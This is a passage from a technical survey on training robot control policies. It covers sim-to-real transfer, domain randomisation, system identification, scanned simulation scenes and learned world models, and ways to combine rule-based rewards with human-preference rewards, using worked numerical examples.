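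A simulated motor typically delivers the commanded force at once, but a real one lags and its gears have some play. The manufacturer's software may also filter commands in ways that customers cannot inspect, and a low battery reduces the available force. These differences can make the robot overshoot, shake or move in jerks, and very small corrections may produce no movement. If a gripper is moving at 0.5 metres per second, an unmodelled delay of 40 milliseconds lets it travel another 20 mm before a correction takes effect, which could easily make it miss a drawer handle.

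Simulated cameras often produce cleaner images than real ones. Many omit lens flare and the distortion that some sensors add to moving objects. Simulators also tend to apply the same random noise everywhere, whereas a real depth camera loses data around the edges of objects. A robot trained on simulated images may therefore fail to recognise a real object or reach for the wrong place.

A physical robot can encounter situations that never occur in the simulator, such as a worn gear, a command dropped by the network, a person leaning across the table, or a safety system stopping the arm at an invisible boundary. The policy wasn't trained on these situations, so it may freeze or keep pushing. Simulator rewards also often use exact contact data that the physical robot lacks, so engineers may be unable to calculate the same reward on the robot.

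These causes are hard to tell apart because a delay, a misleading image or the wrong friction could each make a robot miss a handle. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, separated two of them by running a physical robot on simulated images. The physics was real, so any remaining mismatch had to come from the images, which were the main source of error in their set-up.

### Randomising the physics

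Domain randomisation varies the simulator during training, so that the policy can't depend on any one setting. It takes four steps.

1. An engineer lists the uncertain quantities, such as friction, mass, motor delay and lighting, and chooses a plausible range for each.
2. At the start of every rollout, the simulator draws new values from these ranges.
3. The policy attempts the task without receiving the values, and PPO updates it as usual.
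4. The engineer widens the ranges as the policy improves. Some methods do this automatically, and others use data from the physical robot to set the ranges.

If $\xi$ stands for all the random settings and $J(\pi, \xi)$ for the policy's expected return under them, training now maximises the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\pi, \xi)\big]$$

Suppose the real middle drawer needs a pull of 9 newtons, but the engineer doesn't know this. A policy trained only on a 5-newton drawer may learn a tug that never opens the real one. If training covers everything from 2 to 12 newtons, a range that includes the real drawer, the policy has to learn to keep pulling until the drawer moves. But because one policy must now handle both loose and stiff drawers, it may be slower or clumsier on each. A policy that receives a short history of sensor readings can partly avoid this problem by adjusting to the drawer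 it is opening, as in the teacher–student methods described earlier.

Aljalbout and colleagues credit randomisation with some of the best-known successes in the field, including dexterous robot hands, four-legged robots that walk over difficult ground, and a drone that outraced human champions. But they also credit the drone and some of the walking robots to fitting the simulator to measurements, so these results can't show how much randomisation contributed by itself. Randomisation also can't add an effect that the simulator leaves out, such as bending in an object modelled as rigid.

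The reward can also help with transfer. Penalties on large or abruptly changing actions, like those in the walking reward described earlier, favour smooth movements that depend less on exact motor behaviour. Running the physical robot more slowly has a similar effect.

### Fitting the simulator to measurements

System identification narrows the uncertainty by measuring the physical robot. One way to do this is to replay a recording:

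1. Run the physical robot and record its commands and the resulting positions.
2. Send the same commands to the simulated robot, without letting the policy react.
3. Calculate how far the two sets of positions differ.
4. Adjust friction, mass, delay and other settings to reduce the difference, and repeat.

Aljalbout and colleagues define the replay error over $T$ time steps as

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|s_t^{\mathrm{sim}} - s_t^{\mathrm{real}}\big\|^2$$

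In an invented example, the real drawer is 10, 22 and 36 mm open at three moments, while the simulated one is 12, 26 and 42 mm open. The mean squared error is $(4 + 16 + 36)/3 \approx 18.7$. With more friction in the simulator, the drawer opens 10, 23 and 35 mm, and the error falls to 0.67. One slow pull isn't enough to confirm the new setting, because a heavier drawer with less friction might have moved in much the same way. A faster pull would help distinguish the two possibilities.

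Sometimes no simulator settings reproduce a robot's real motion, for instance when a rigid-body simulator has to represent a soft arm. Engineers can then train a network on the differences between simulated and real motion and use it to correct the simulator's predictions. Researchers have done this for the air forces on a fast drone and for a soft robot arm driven by air pressure.

Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, measured how much accurate simulated physics helps a robot learn to push a T-shaped block across a table into a target position. For this experiment they used a second simulator in place of the real world so that they could remove the physics mismatch completely. Each policy learned from 50 demonstrations in the stand-in world and 2,000 in the ordinary simulator. With identical physics,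 the policy did 15.5 per cent better than with the smallest mismatch tested. Moving the block's simulated centre of mass by several centimetres made less additional difference. The last bit of accuracy may therefore improve performance the most, but it is also the hardest to achieve with a physical robot.

### Mixing simulated and real data

Wei and colleagues' main experiments used a physical arm and tested whether simulated demonstrations can make up for a shortage of real ones. A person steered the arm to record the real demonstrations, and a planning program generated the simulated ones. The policy learned to imitate both, with no reward involved. Its training loss was

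$$L = \alpha L_{\mathrm{real}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\mathrm{sim}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of training examples that come from real data. Simply pooling 10 real and 2,000 simulated demonstrations of similar length would make $\alpha$ about 0.005, so the real ones would hardly count. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.25 means that training draws on each real demonstration about 67 times as often as on each simulated one.

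With only 10 real demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 2 of 20 physical trials, and the best mixture of real and simulated demonstrations raised that to 14. With 50 real demonstrations, the best mixture raised successes from 10 to 19. Wei and colleagues chose the best mixture after testing several, which slightly inflates these figures, but every mixture did better than the real data alone. With 150 real demonstrations, the policy succeeded in all 20 trials without simulated data, so adding it could not measurably improve the result.

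More simulated data helped only up to a point, and raising that limit required more real data. In the experiments with a stand-in world, the error in the policy's predicted actions was roughly proportional to

$$N_{\mathrm{sim}}^{-0.285} \cdot N_{\mathrm{target}}^{-0.587}$$

where $N_{\mathrm{target}}$ counts demonstrations from the world in which the policy will work. Doubling those reduces the error by about 33 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for doubling the simulated ones. A simulated demonstration usually costs so much less that it may still be the better purchase.

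The policies also learned to distinguish the two worlds. A simple classifier could identify the source of an image with 100 per cent accuracy from the policy's image features, and with 74 to 93 per cent from its last layer. This distinction was useful when the physics differed between the worlds. If the simulated images then matched the target images perfectly, the policy did slightly worse, apparently because it could no longer infer which physics applied. Adding a label for the world restored its performance. When the physics also matched, identical images improved performance.

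These results come from one pushing task, in which friction largely determines where the block goes. For a robot that grips objects firmly, better physics might matter less and better images might matter more.

### Building simulations from scans

A standard simulated kitchen may look nothing like the one where a robot will work, so Jain and colleagues build simulations from video of the real place.

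1. A user films the scene for two to five minutes, with a printed board in view that fixes its scale and orientation. The robot needs its own recording, but only once.
2. Software works out where the camera was for every frame and fits a large collection of small coloured discs that together reproduce the video. This technique, a form of Gaussian splatting, can render the scene from any angle, including that of a moving camera on the robot's wrist.
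3. The software extracts solid surfaces from the discs and loads them into IsaacSim, a physics simulator, which calculates the contacts.
4. TRELLIS, the picture-to-object generator from the stability experiments described earlier, creates the movable objects from photographs.
5. The user arranges the scene and writes a success test.

A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total. But the scan captures shape and appearance much better than physics. Contact settings are IsaacSim's defaults and the user estimates the objects' masses, so a simulated drawer might look right but slide far too easily.

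Jain and colleagues use their scenes to test policies that have learned from real robot data. Small visual differences, such as missing shadows between objects, initially made the results unreliable. They therefore fine-tune each policy for 1,000 steps on a mixture of its original data and about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes, so that it adapts to the simulator's appearance without training on the test tasks. This means the test measures a slightly altered copy of the policy.

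### Comparing simulated and real scores

To test whether a simulator's scores predict real ones, researchers run several policies of different quality both in simulation and on a real robot. The starting scenes should match. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), software overlays each simulated starting scene on the live camera image, and a person moves the real objects until they line up with the overlay.

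The usual summary is the Pearson correlation. If policy $i$ scores $x_i$ in simulation and $y_i$ on the robot, with averages $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

A correlation near 1 means that real scores rise in proportion to simulated ones, even if the two are not equal. On the drawer task, average simulated success was 17.2 per cent for the supervised policy, 27.4 per cent after training on Robometer and 31.1 per cent after training on the task-completion signal. The physical rates were 10.8, 17.5 and 20.0 per cent. The correlation rounds to 1.00, although every physical rate is more than a third lower than the simulated one. Three points are too few to prove much, but they show how a simulator could be good for choosing between policies and bad for predicting how often the chosen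 policy will succeed.

A second measure, mean maximum rank violation, shows how serious the ranking mistakes are. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real-world success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order, then averages these differences. Suppose three policies succeed 20, 50 and 60 per cent of the time on the robot, and the simulator swaps the best two. The result is $(0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 \approx 0.07$. Swapping the best and worst would give a much higher value.

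Jain and colleagues compared vision-language-action models in six pairs of real and simulated scenes, with 20 physical and 50 simulated rollouts per policy on each task. The correlation between real and simulated scores averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. The simulated scores also correlated at 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, where evaluators rate policies on physical robots. These results are strong, but they cover only a handful of policies. With four policies, unrelated scores would have a correlation of at least 0.81 about one time in ten. The soft-body study found correlations of at least 0.897 when it ran more simulated rollouts to reduce random error. Its tasks included packing a soft toy, so good agreement is possible for at least some objects that bend.

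Agreement was much worse in other conditions:

- Without the fine-tuning on simulated demonstrations, Jain and colleagues' correlations were too low to rank the policies accurately.
- Fine-tuning for too long also reduced the correlation.
- On LIBERO, nearly all the policies succeeded 90 to 95 per cent of the time, although some were good on the physical robot and others were poor.
- Their scenes leave out the soft objects and complex contacts that appear in RoboArena.

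The LIBERO result affects how much weight to give the earlier reward-training results. An improvement from 91 to 99 per cent on that benchmark shows that the training method works in simulation, but it may be very weak evidence of how well the method would work on a physical arm.

A simulator that works well for testing policies may be less reliable for training them. The policies in Jain and colleagues' comparison had not trained on rewards from those scenes, so they had no chance to learn to exploit errors in them. Reward training provides that chance, and it seems to have made the text-to-motion models described earlier depend partly on the simulator that supplied their rewards. A team that trains policies in a scanned scene should therefore measure the correlation again with those policies.

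### Learned world models

A world model can replace the physics engine by generating the camera images that should follow a planned sequence of actions. Because it learns from recordings of real robots, it can reproduce shadows, motion blur and folding cloth without hand-written equations for them. But generated images don't provide the measurement needed to apply the 54 mm rule, so another network has to score them, which brings back the problems of visual reward models. On the drawer task, the world model could show the wrong drawer opening and still get a high score from the other network.

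In *RISE*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the π0.5 model this way for a physical two-armed robot. Each round of practice has four steps.

1. The policy receives real images from a recording and proposes a short sequence of actions.
2. A video model generates the images that those actions would produce.
3. A value network scores how close each generated image is to completing the task.
4. The policy trains on the proposed actions, each labelled with its estimated advantage, much as in Amin and colleagues' method.

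For $H$ generated images $\hat{o}$ and a value network $V$, the advantage is

$$A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} V(\hat{o}_{t+k}) - V(o_t)$$

If the current image scores 0.40 and the next three score 0.42, 0.46 and 0.50, the advantage is 0.06. Errors build up in generated video, so the policy acts at most twice in a row before starting again from a real image. That is too short to complete a task, so the method needs a progress score instead of a task-completion signal.

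The table gives success rates in per cent on the physical robot. They are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 trials each.

| Method | Sorting bricks on a moving belt | Packing a backpack | Closing a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 trained on demonstrations | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| Imitating human corrections | 15 | 50 | 40 |
| PPO | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| DSRL, which adjusts only the model's starting noise | 10 | 10 | 10 |
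| RECAP, Amin and colleagues' method | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| RISE | 85 | 85 | 95 |

Yang and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, with similar computing budgets. A PPO specialist might have got better results from it, but the lead over RECAP is large on every task, and both methods used the same starting model and recorded data.

The scoring network needed examples of failure because a network trained only to predict how far through a demonstration each image came tends to miss small mistakes. Yang and colleagues first trained it on that prediction, then added a signal of +1 at the end of successful attempts and −1 at the end of failed ones. In a separate set of brick-sorting runs, the full method succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent without this signal.

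Real data also remained important. In another test, the success rate was 5 per cent when recordings made up 10 per cent of the training data, 50 per cent when they made up 60 per cent, and 30 per cent when they made up 90 per cent. The method reduces robot time but requires a great deal of computation. Training the video model took about a week on 16 H100 processors, and task-specific training took another three days on eight processors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model can still generate physically impossible events in unusual situations.

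In *ReWorld*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to improve the video generator itself. They describe videos that look right but violate physics, such as one in which a hand passes through a cup. To build a reward, they had GPT-4o score robot videos from 1 to 6 on physical realism, plausible robot movement, task completion and image quality. They then selected more than 235,000 pairs of videos, favouring those that differed clearly in one quality and little in the others, and fitted a reward model to them with the Bradley-Terry loss.

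As with the flow-matching robot models, the probabilities that PPO needs are impractical to calculate for this kind of video generator. Peng and colleagues approximate the ratio between new and old probabilities using the error $L$ that the model makes when it removes noise from the video:

$$\rho \approx e^{L_{\mathrm{old}} - L_{\mathrm{new}}}$$

If the error falls from 0.50 to 0.40, PPO treats the video as $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$ times as likely. Peng and colleagues report better physical realism and robot movement on a benchmark they designed for these failures. However, GPT-4o judged what counted as realistic for the reward. It might detect a hand passing through a cup, but it would probably miss a drawer that slides with half the correct friction.

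World models currently seem better suited to short practice on familiar tasks than to testing policies in new places. Jain and colleagues ran their policies in Ctrl-World, an openly available video model, and had people score the results. Ctrl-World often generated objects incorrectly when the robot touched them, and its mean maximum rank violation was 0.22. Yang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training their video model on the three target tasks and restarting it often.

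### Where robot experience should come from

Researchers disagree about whether robots should get most of their practice in simulators or in the real world. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder expects them to get it in physics simulation built from real scenes. Vedder argues that language models trained only to imitate text tended to guess confidently and then build on their own mistakes, and that reinforcement learning on outcomes made them much more reliable. Robot models still learn mainly by imitation and have similar reliability problems. Vedder thinks they will need reinforcement learning too, because it is unworkable for people to correct a robot by hand on every new task.

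Simulators can run the necessary attempts in parallel, and the large gains described earlier show that reward training works in simulation. There is also some evidence that the trained behaviour transfers to physical robots. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes policies that learned complex manipulation entirely in simulations of real tasks, then ran for hours on physical robots. The company also found that its simulated tests predicted which policies would do better on the robots. World Labs had just acquired the simulation company behind this work, so it has a commercial interest in the approach.

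Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects models to make better use of simulation once they have learned a lot from real data. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, he told Patel that a pilot benefits from a flight simulator because the pilot already knows that the goal is to fly a real aircraft, whereas a model trained on several kinds of data has no such goal and only learns to do well on each. He also argues that a system can use a simulator to rehearse what it already knows, but not to gain new information about the world.

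Levine's 2025 essay "Sporks of AGI" criticises substitutes for real robot data, including simulation, human videos and hand-held grippers. Readers discussing the essay took its central argument to be that stronger models get better at distinguishing substitute data from real data, so less of what they learn from the substitutes carries over, and that hiding the difference from a model weakens it. One reader objected that the question that matters is how much real data a robot needs, since tennis players develop most of their skill through drills.

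Wei and colleagues' experiments support parts of both positions. Their policies learned to distinguish simulation from reality, and hiding the difference harmed them when the physics differed. Yet simulated demonstrations still raised success from 2 to 14 out of 20. Scanning weakens the argument about information because it brings real shapes and appearances into the simulator, but the argument still applies to friction and mass when engineers use default values or guesses. Levine is a co-author of *PolaRiS*, so the disagreement is mostly about training, not about whether simulation is useful for testing.

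Reinforcement learning on physical robots can work well, as HIL-SERL and Amin and colleagues' experiments showed, but the results depend heavily on the method. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, RECAP improved on the starting model in all three tasks, whereas PPO reduced success from 35 to 10 per cent on two of them. The successful methods save robot time by reusing old data and drawing on human help. PPO discards each batch of data after a few updates, which is much less of a problem in a simulator.

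The main practical obstacle to training directly on physical robots is the number of attempts required. Chen and colleagues' simulated LIBERO training used the equivalent of 256,000 full-length rollouts. If each took a minute, one physical arm would need 178 days of continuous operation, and 100 arms would need just under two days. Levine says the arms at Physical Intelligence cost about $3,000 each, down from $30,000 for those he bought when starting a laboratory at Berkeley. At the lower price, 100 arms would cost about $300,000, but someone would still have to put the objects back after every attempt.

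## Choosing between the two sources and combining them

Few tasks need only one source of reward, so engineers can choose a source for each requirement separately and then combine the results.

### Splitting the requirements

1. Write each requirement as a separate sentence that a rollout can meet or fail.
2. Ask whether a full recording of the simulator's state would settle it. If so, write a rule, apply it to a few dozen rollouts and compare the results with a person's verdicts.
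3. If the recording contains the information but no rule agrees well with people, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them.
4. If the requirement depends on what a person nearby would feel or do, test it with people, because a simulator without people has nothing to measure.

For the drawer task, the split might look like this:

| Requirement | What settles it | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|
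| The middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open | Drawer position | Rule |
| The upper drawer opens no more than 20 mm further | Drawer position | Rule |
| The arm never presses with more than 30 newtons | Contact force | Rule, with a check on the physical arm |
| The movement looks calm | The whole motion, with no agreed formula | Comparisons |
| A person at the cabinet feels safe | That person's reaction | Trials with people |

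Comparing a rule-based measure with people's judgments shows how much the measure misses. *HumanTracker* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for humanoid controllers that follow recorded human motion. Six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics compared 12,000 pairs of clips, most of them five seconds long. On pairs with a clear preference, the usual measure, average joint error, agreed with the raters 80.5 per cent of the time. A robot can match the recorded pose closely while its feet slide across the floor, and the sliding barely affects joint error. The best of six simple measures reached about 84 per cent agreement, and HumanScore, a reward model trained on the raters' choices, reached 90.8 per cent.

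HumanScore was trained on labels from raters who watched videos, but it takes the simulator's state as input, including the forces on the feet. Its score therefore doesn't depend on the camera angle, although the raters' labels might. Liu, Qi and colleagues leave training a controller on HumanScore to future work, so nobody knows yet how well the score resists reward hacking.

People's reactions are harder to predict from a simulation. In *A Multi-Layer Sim-to-Real Framework for Gaze-Driven Assistive Neck Exoskeletons* (2026), people tried three controllers for a device that moves the wearer's head, in virtual reality and on the physical device. The controller they liked least in virtual reality was the most popular on the physical device. One likely reason is that the virtual version could not push on the wearer's head.

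Adding a virtual person to the simulator helps only to the extent that the virtual person resembles the real users. *Learning Ankle Exoskeleton Control for Reactive Standing Balance Through Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (2026) trained a balance controller on a virtual human weighing 74.5 kg. The controller worked on a physical device, but the benefit varied between users, and the simulation had underestimated the improvement.

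### What each source costs

One PPO run on the drawer task produces 5,040 rollouts. Assuming 30 seconds each, a person would need 42 hours to judge them all. Judging all the rollouts from Luo and colleagues' eight runs on Robometer's score would take 336 hours. Judging the 512 rollouts used in their check before training would take about 4.3 hours.

Building a simulation can take much less time than that. Each of Jain and colleagues' scanned scenes took less than 20 minutes of human work, including the success test. A cabinet would take longer, since someone has to add the rails and handles and find realistic friction values. But even if this took a 40-hour week, it would use about as much human time as judging a single run, and further runs would need no additional human time.

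However, human labels don't remove the need for a simulation if the rollouts come from one. Without a simulator, a physical arm has to make all 5,040 attempts, and pushing the drawers back would take another 42 hours at 30 seconds each. Not every rollout needs a label, and a person could judge the 384 used for the drawer classifier in 3.2 hours. Once a simulation exists, each requirement can therefore be handled by writing a rule or spending an afternoon on labels. A rule takes less effort if it works, but the time needed for labeling is seldom a good reason to keep a rule that fails.

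### Adding the two rewards

The simplest way to combine the sources is a weighted sum. *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2016) tested this on a small humanoid robot whose elbow had to follow a moving target. The programmed reward was 1 when the joint was close to the target and −0.5 otherwise, and a person could add 1 or subtract 0.5 by pressing a key. Training on key presses alone gave the largest errors. Adding them to the programmed reward seemed to reduce the error, but the study had only one participant, who was also controlling the robot with muscle signals.

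Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, added the two kinds of reward together on a larger scale to make simulated robot hands move more like human ones. They started with 20 two-handed tasks, such as passing an object or opening a bottle, and dropped three that were too difficult. For each task, they trained ten policies on a programmed reward. Five raters then watched pairs of attempts and chose the more human-like one, or answered "not sure". Each round had 1,000 comparisons that took 10 to 20 seconds each, or about three to six hours in total.

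The reward model received only the hand's joint positions and commands over a third of a second, so the same model could serve every task. Ding and colleagues scaled the model's score to match the size of the task reward, added the two together, and fine-tuned the policies with PPO. They went through this cycle four times. The table gives percentages.

| Tasks | Raters preferred tuned policy | Raters preferred original | Not sure | Success, original → tuned |
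|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 training tasks, first round | 25.1 | 22.2 | 52.7 | |
| 17 training tasks, final round | 35.7 | 13.4 | 50.9 | 55 → 47 |
| Four new tasks, final round | 24.9 | 13.0 | 62.1 | 48 → 47 |

The hands moved more naturally, but success on the training tasks fell by 8 points. The same five raters supplied the labels and judged the results, so the improvement may partly reflect their own tastes. Still, the learned reward lowered success much less than hand-written penalties for torque and energy did. On four of the tasks, average success fell from 71 to 69 per cent with the learned reward and to 45 per cent with the penalties.

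Adding a written reward to a learned one doesn't require human raters if a model can supply the preferences. *CoRe* (2026) combines the two rewards this way, using comparisons from a vision-language model.

### Using success as a gate

A weighted sum lets a pleasant style make up for failing the task. For example, one rollout might open the middle drawer 60 mm with a jerk, while another glides smoothly to the handle but opens the drawer only 40 mm. A reward model for calm movement gives them hypothetical scores $P$ of 0.2 and 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. $S$ is 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

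| Rollout | $S$ | $P$ | Sum: $0.4S + 0.6P$ | Gate: $S(1 + P)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerky, 60 mm open | 1 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 1.2 |
| Smooth, 40 mm open | 0 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0 |

The sum gives the failure a higher reward. With the gate, every failure gets 0 and every success gets at least 1, so no failure can outscore a success.

A smaller weight on preference would fix the ranking in this example. With $S + 0.5P$, a failure scores at most 0.5. But training maximises the average reward, which a policy can still raise by failing in ways that people prefer. A policy that succeeds in 30 per cent of rollouts and always scores 0.2 for calmness averages 0.40, while one that succeeds in only 10 per cent but always scores 0.9 averages 0.55. Under the gate, they average 0.36 and 0.19, so the more successful policy ranks higher.

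The gate doesn't remove the trade-off entirely. A policy that succeeds calmly 35 per cent of the time, with a preference score of 0.9, would average a reward of 0.665, while one that succeeds roughly 50 per cent of the time would average 0.60. Shrinking the bonus to $S(1 + 0.2P)$ reverses this ranking. The preference score also has to stay above zero. A clumsy success with a raw Bradley-Terry score of −3 would get a reward of −2, less than a failure would. Converting the raw scores to a range from 0 to 1, as HumanScore does for reporting, avoids the problem.

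Most direct comparisons between sums and gates come from research on language models. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model learned to earn rewards for good behaviour while its answers got worse. Giving those rewards only for correct answers stopped this. *VeriGate* (2026) also found that a gate worked better than mixing a correctness reward and a step-by-step reward with a fixed weight.

Robot designers also use gates between physical goals. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft with arms to catch a tumbling object. The spacecraft earns a reward for stopping the tumbling only after it has approached the object, tracked it with its arms and made well-centred contact. Otherwise, it could collect that reward by nudging the object with the tip of an arm.

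### When few rollouts pass

A gate discards the preference scores of every failed rollout. For the supervised drawer policy, calmness would count in only about 22 of the 126 rollouts in a batch. At a success rate of 1 per cent, it would count in about one.

GRPO loses even more, because it can compare the style of successes only when a group contains at least two. A lone success gets the same advantage whether it was calm or rough, because its reward is divided by the spread of rewards in the group, which grows in proportion to that reward. About 41 per cent of groups of eight contain two or more successes at a 17.2 per cent success rate, but only 0.3 per cent do at a 1 per cent success rate.

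*What Broke & Why* recommends starting with supervised training, giving partial credit or beginning with easier tasks. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that multiplying a 0-or-1 reward by a bonus is the same as gating. With graded rewards for language models, it found that multiplication worked better than a hard threshold. But partial credit can let a failure score higher than a success. On the drawer task, multiplying the fraction opened by $1 + P$ gives the smooth 40 mm failure $0.74 \times 1.9 \approx 1.41$, more than the jerky success's 1.2.

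Keeping the two parts separate avoids this:

$$R = \mathrm{clip}(d/54,\ 0,\ 1) + S\,P$$

The smooth failure now gets 0.74 and the jerky success 1.2. Progress counts in every rollout, but calmness counts only in successful ones. Partial credit can still favour a policy that always stops just short, so the designer may want to phase it out once successes are common.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) offers another compromise for language models. A rule sorts answers into correct and incorrect, and a reward model ranks them only within each group. This worked better than adding the two scores. The method also provides a training signal when the rule marks every answer incorrect, but on the drawer task that signal might only teach the arm to fail in ways the reward model ranks higher.

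### Adjusting to preferences after simulator training

Training on the simulator reward first makes successes common enough for preferences to be useful. Language-model developers have used the same order. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1 first learned from problems whose answers a program could check, then finished with supervised and preference-based training to improve its language skills.

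The later stage may weaken the skill learned in the earlier one. Ding and colleagues kept the task reward throughout fine-tuning, but the success rate still fell by 8 points. A KL penalty for moving away from the simulator-trained policy should limit this loss, and giving the human-feedback reward only when the task succeeds would avoid rewarding failures that people find pleasant.

If a simulator can measure all the competing qualities, users can adjust the balance between them without further training. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) trained a humanoid robot in 4,096 parallel simulations to follow commands and to give way when pushed. The policy receives the weights for these two goals as an input, so a user can change them while the robot is operating. This helps when people disagree about how much each quality matters,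 but it can't account for a quality that nobody knows how to measure.

### Letting comments revise the reward code

People can also correct a written reward by describing what they dislike. In Ma and colleagues' *Eureka* experiments, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and typed comments in everyday language. The comments replaced the automatic summary of each reward term, and GPT-4 wrote one new reward function per round instead of 16. The aim was a natural running gait, which is hard to express as a fitness function.

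Ma and colleagues then showed pairs of videos in random order to 20 students who had not worked on the research. Each pair compared the policy trained with human comments with the best policy from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the policy trained with comments, which ran more slowly but had a steadier and safer gait. The fitness function for this task was forward speed, so the automatic search would have scored the preferred gait lower.

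The comments result in reward code that an engineer can read and reuse, and they need no reward model. But they reflect the taste of whoever wrote them, and the language model has to translate words such as "natural" into state variables. When *Eureka* started from a human-written reward, its final reward outperformed both that one and those it wrote from scratch on every task tested. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward.

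### Recent work on gait and comfort

*Predictive Style Matching* (2026) notes that walking robots trained only on task rewards often develop stiff, asymmetric gaits. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) uses human comparisons to train a four-legged robot's gait in simulation. As described earlier, clips from one policy can look too similar to judge, so after each update of the reward model, the method trains a new policy from scratch and compares its rollouts with those of earlier policies, ten pairs at a time. A second network learns which pairs people can tell apart, and the policy earns extra reward for being distinguishable. Kadokawa and colleagues report that this needed fewer comparisons than earlier methods, and they ran the resulting policies on a physical robot.

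Other gait researchers reduce the need for human raters or use them only for evaluation. *MAPL* (2026) replaces them with pretrained models that score speed tracking, stability and smoothness. *ROOT* (2026) searches for rewards for styles such as a crab-like crawl. It uses vision-language models to assess posture from three camera views and the simulator's state to check which feet touch the ground. Checking contacts as well as posture is useful because a movement can look right and still have the wrong contacts. People then compare some of the final videos to evaluate the results.

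*RLSLM* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a discomfort formula based on earlier psychological experiments, which measured how much discomfort people feel when a walker approaches from different positions. In the formula, discomfort falls with the square of distance and is higher in front of a person's face. Leaving aside a term for collisions, the person's contribution is 1.07 directly in front and 0.63 behind. The simulated walker also earns a reward for progress and loses a point for every 45 cm step, so it has to balance comfort against the length of its detour.

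Thirty people then stood in virtual reality while a walker passed them along paths from three methods. Their comfort ratings for the new method averaged 4.21 out of 5, which was 1.12 points above the better of two older rule-based methods. The participants were university students and staff aged 18 to 29. Because they stood still and the walker followed a fixed path, the study measured how people felt but not how they would move in response.

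A simulator can include pedestrians who step aside, as in the tests in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026). That robot has a comfort threshold of 0.5 metres. But simulated pedestrians move only as programmed, so the result still needs testing with people. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) bases its reward on rules about personal distance and leaves both a human preference study and trials on a physical robot to future work.

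### Human judgement in the rule and in the labels

Human judgement determines the reward whether it comes from physics simulation or from human feedback. An engineer chose the 54 mm threshold, just as a rater chooses between two clips. But a rule and a set of labels differ in how easily other people can find and fix a bad judgement.

Anyone who reads the drawer rule can see that it counts opening both drawers as success, and can argue about whether it should. Someone checking the human labels can replay the videos and see each choice but not the reason for it, and the reward model turns thousands of those choices into network weights. The raters' instructions are easier to inspect, and they can include a gate like the ones written in software. Liu, Qi and colleagues had raters check for falls and unfinished motions first, and only then compare jitter, foot sliding, consistency and naturalness.

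The preferences used to train a robot may not come from people. *SPLC* (2026) learns a reward for robots in crowds from preferences defined by collisions, progress and time spent too close to pedestrians, all of which could be measured automatically. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the preference-based methods proposed from 2012 to 2024 were tested with people other than the authors. Recruiting more raters can bring in a wider range of views than one engineer has, which is why *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recruited raters online to judge a social robot's gestures.

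People can find errors in a rule before training by applying it to a few unusual rollouts, such as one that leaves a block upside down. Errors in a reward model are easier to miss because they may affect only one kind of rollout, as Robometer's did on the drawer task. However, people can miss mistakes even in a rule they can read, as *Eureka*'s published penalty for fast spinning shows.

An engineer can correct a rule by editing a line, then rescore all stored rollouts within seconds to see what changed. Correcting a reward model usually requires new labels and refitting, which may also change scores that were already right. In both cases, the policy then needs more training.

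Some researchers are trying to make learned rewards easier to correct. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names the feature it is unsure about before asking for a demonstration, so the person knows what to show. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets people type corrections that change which features a learned reward uses. In its user study, the method had learned the intended reward by the end of a series of corrections, while the alternatives got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. The researchers set preferences, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, in advance, so the study did not test what happens when users change their minds.
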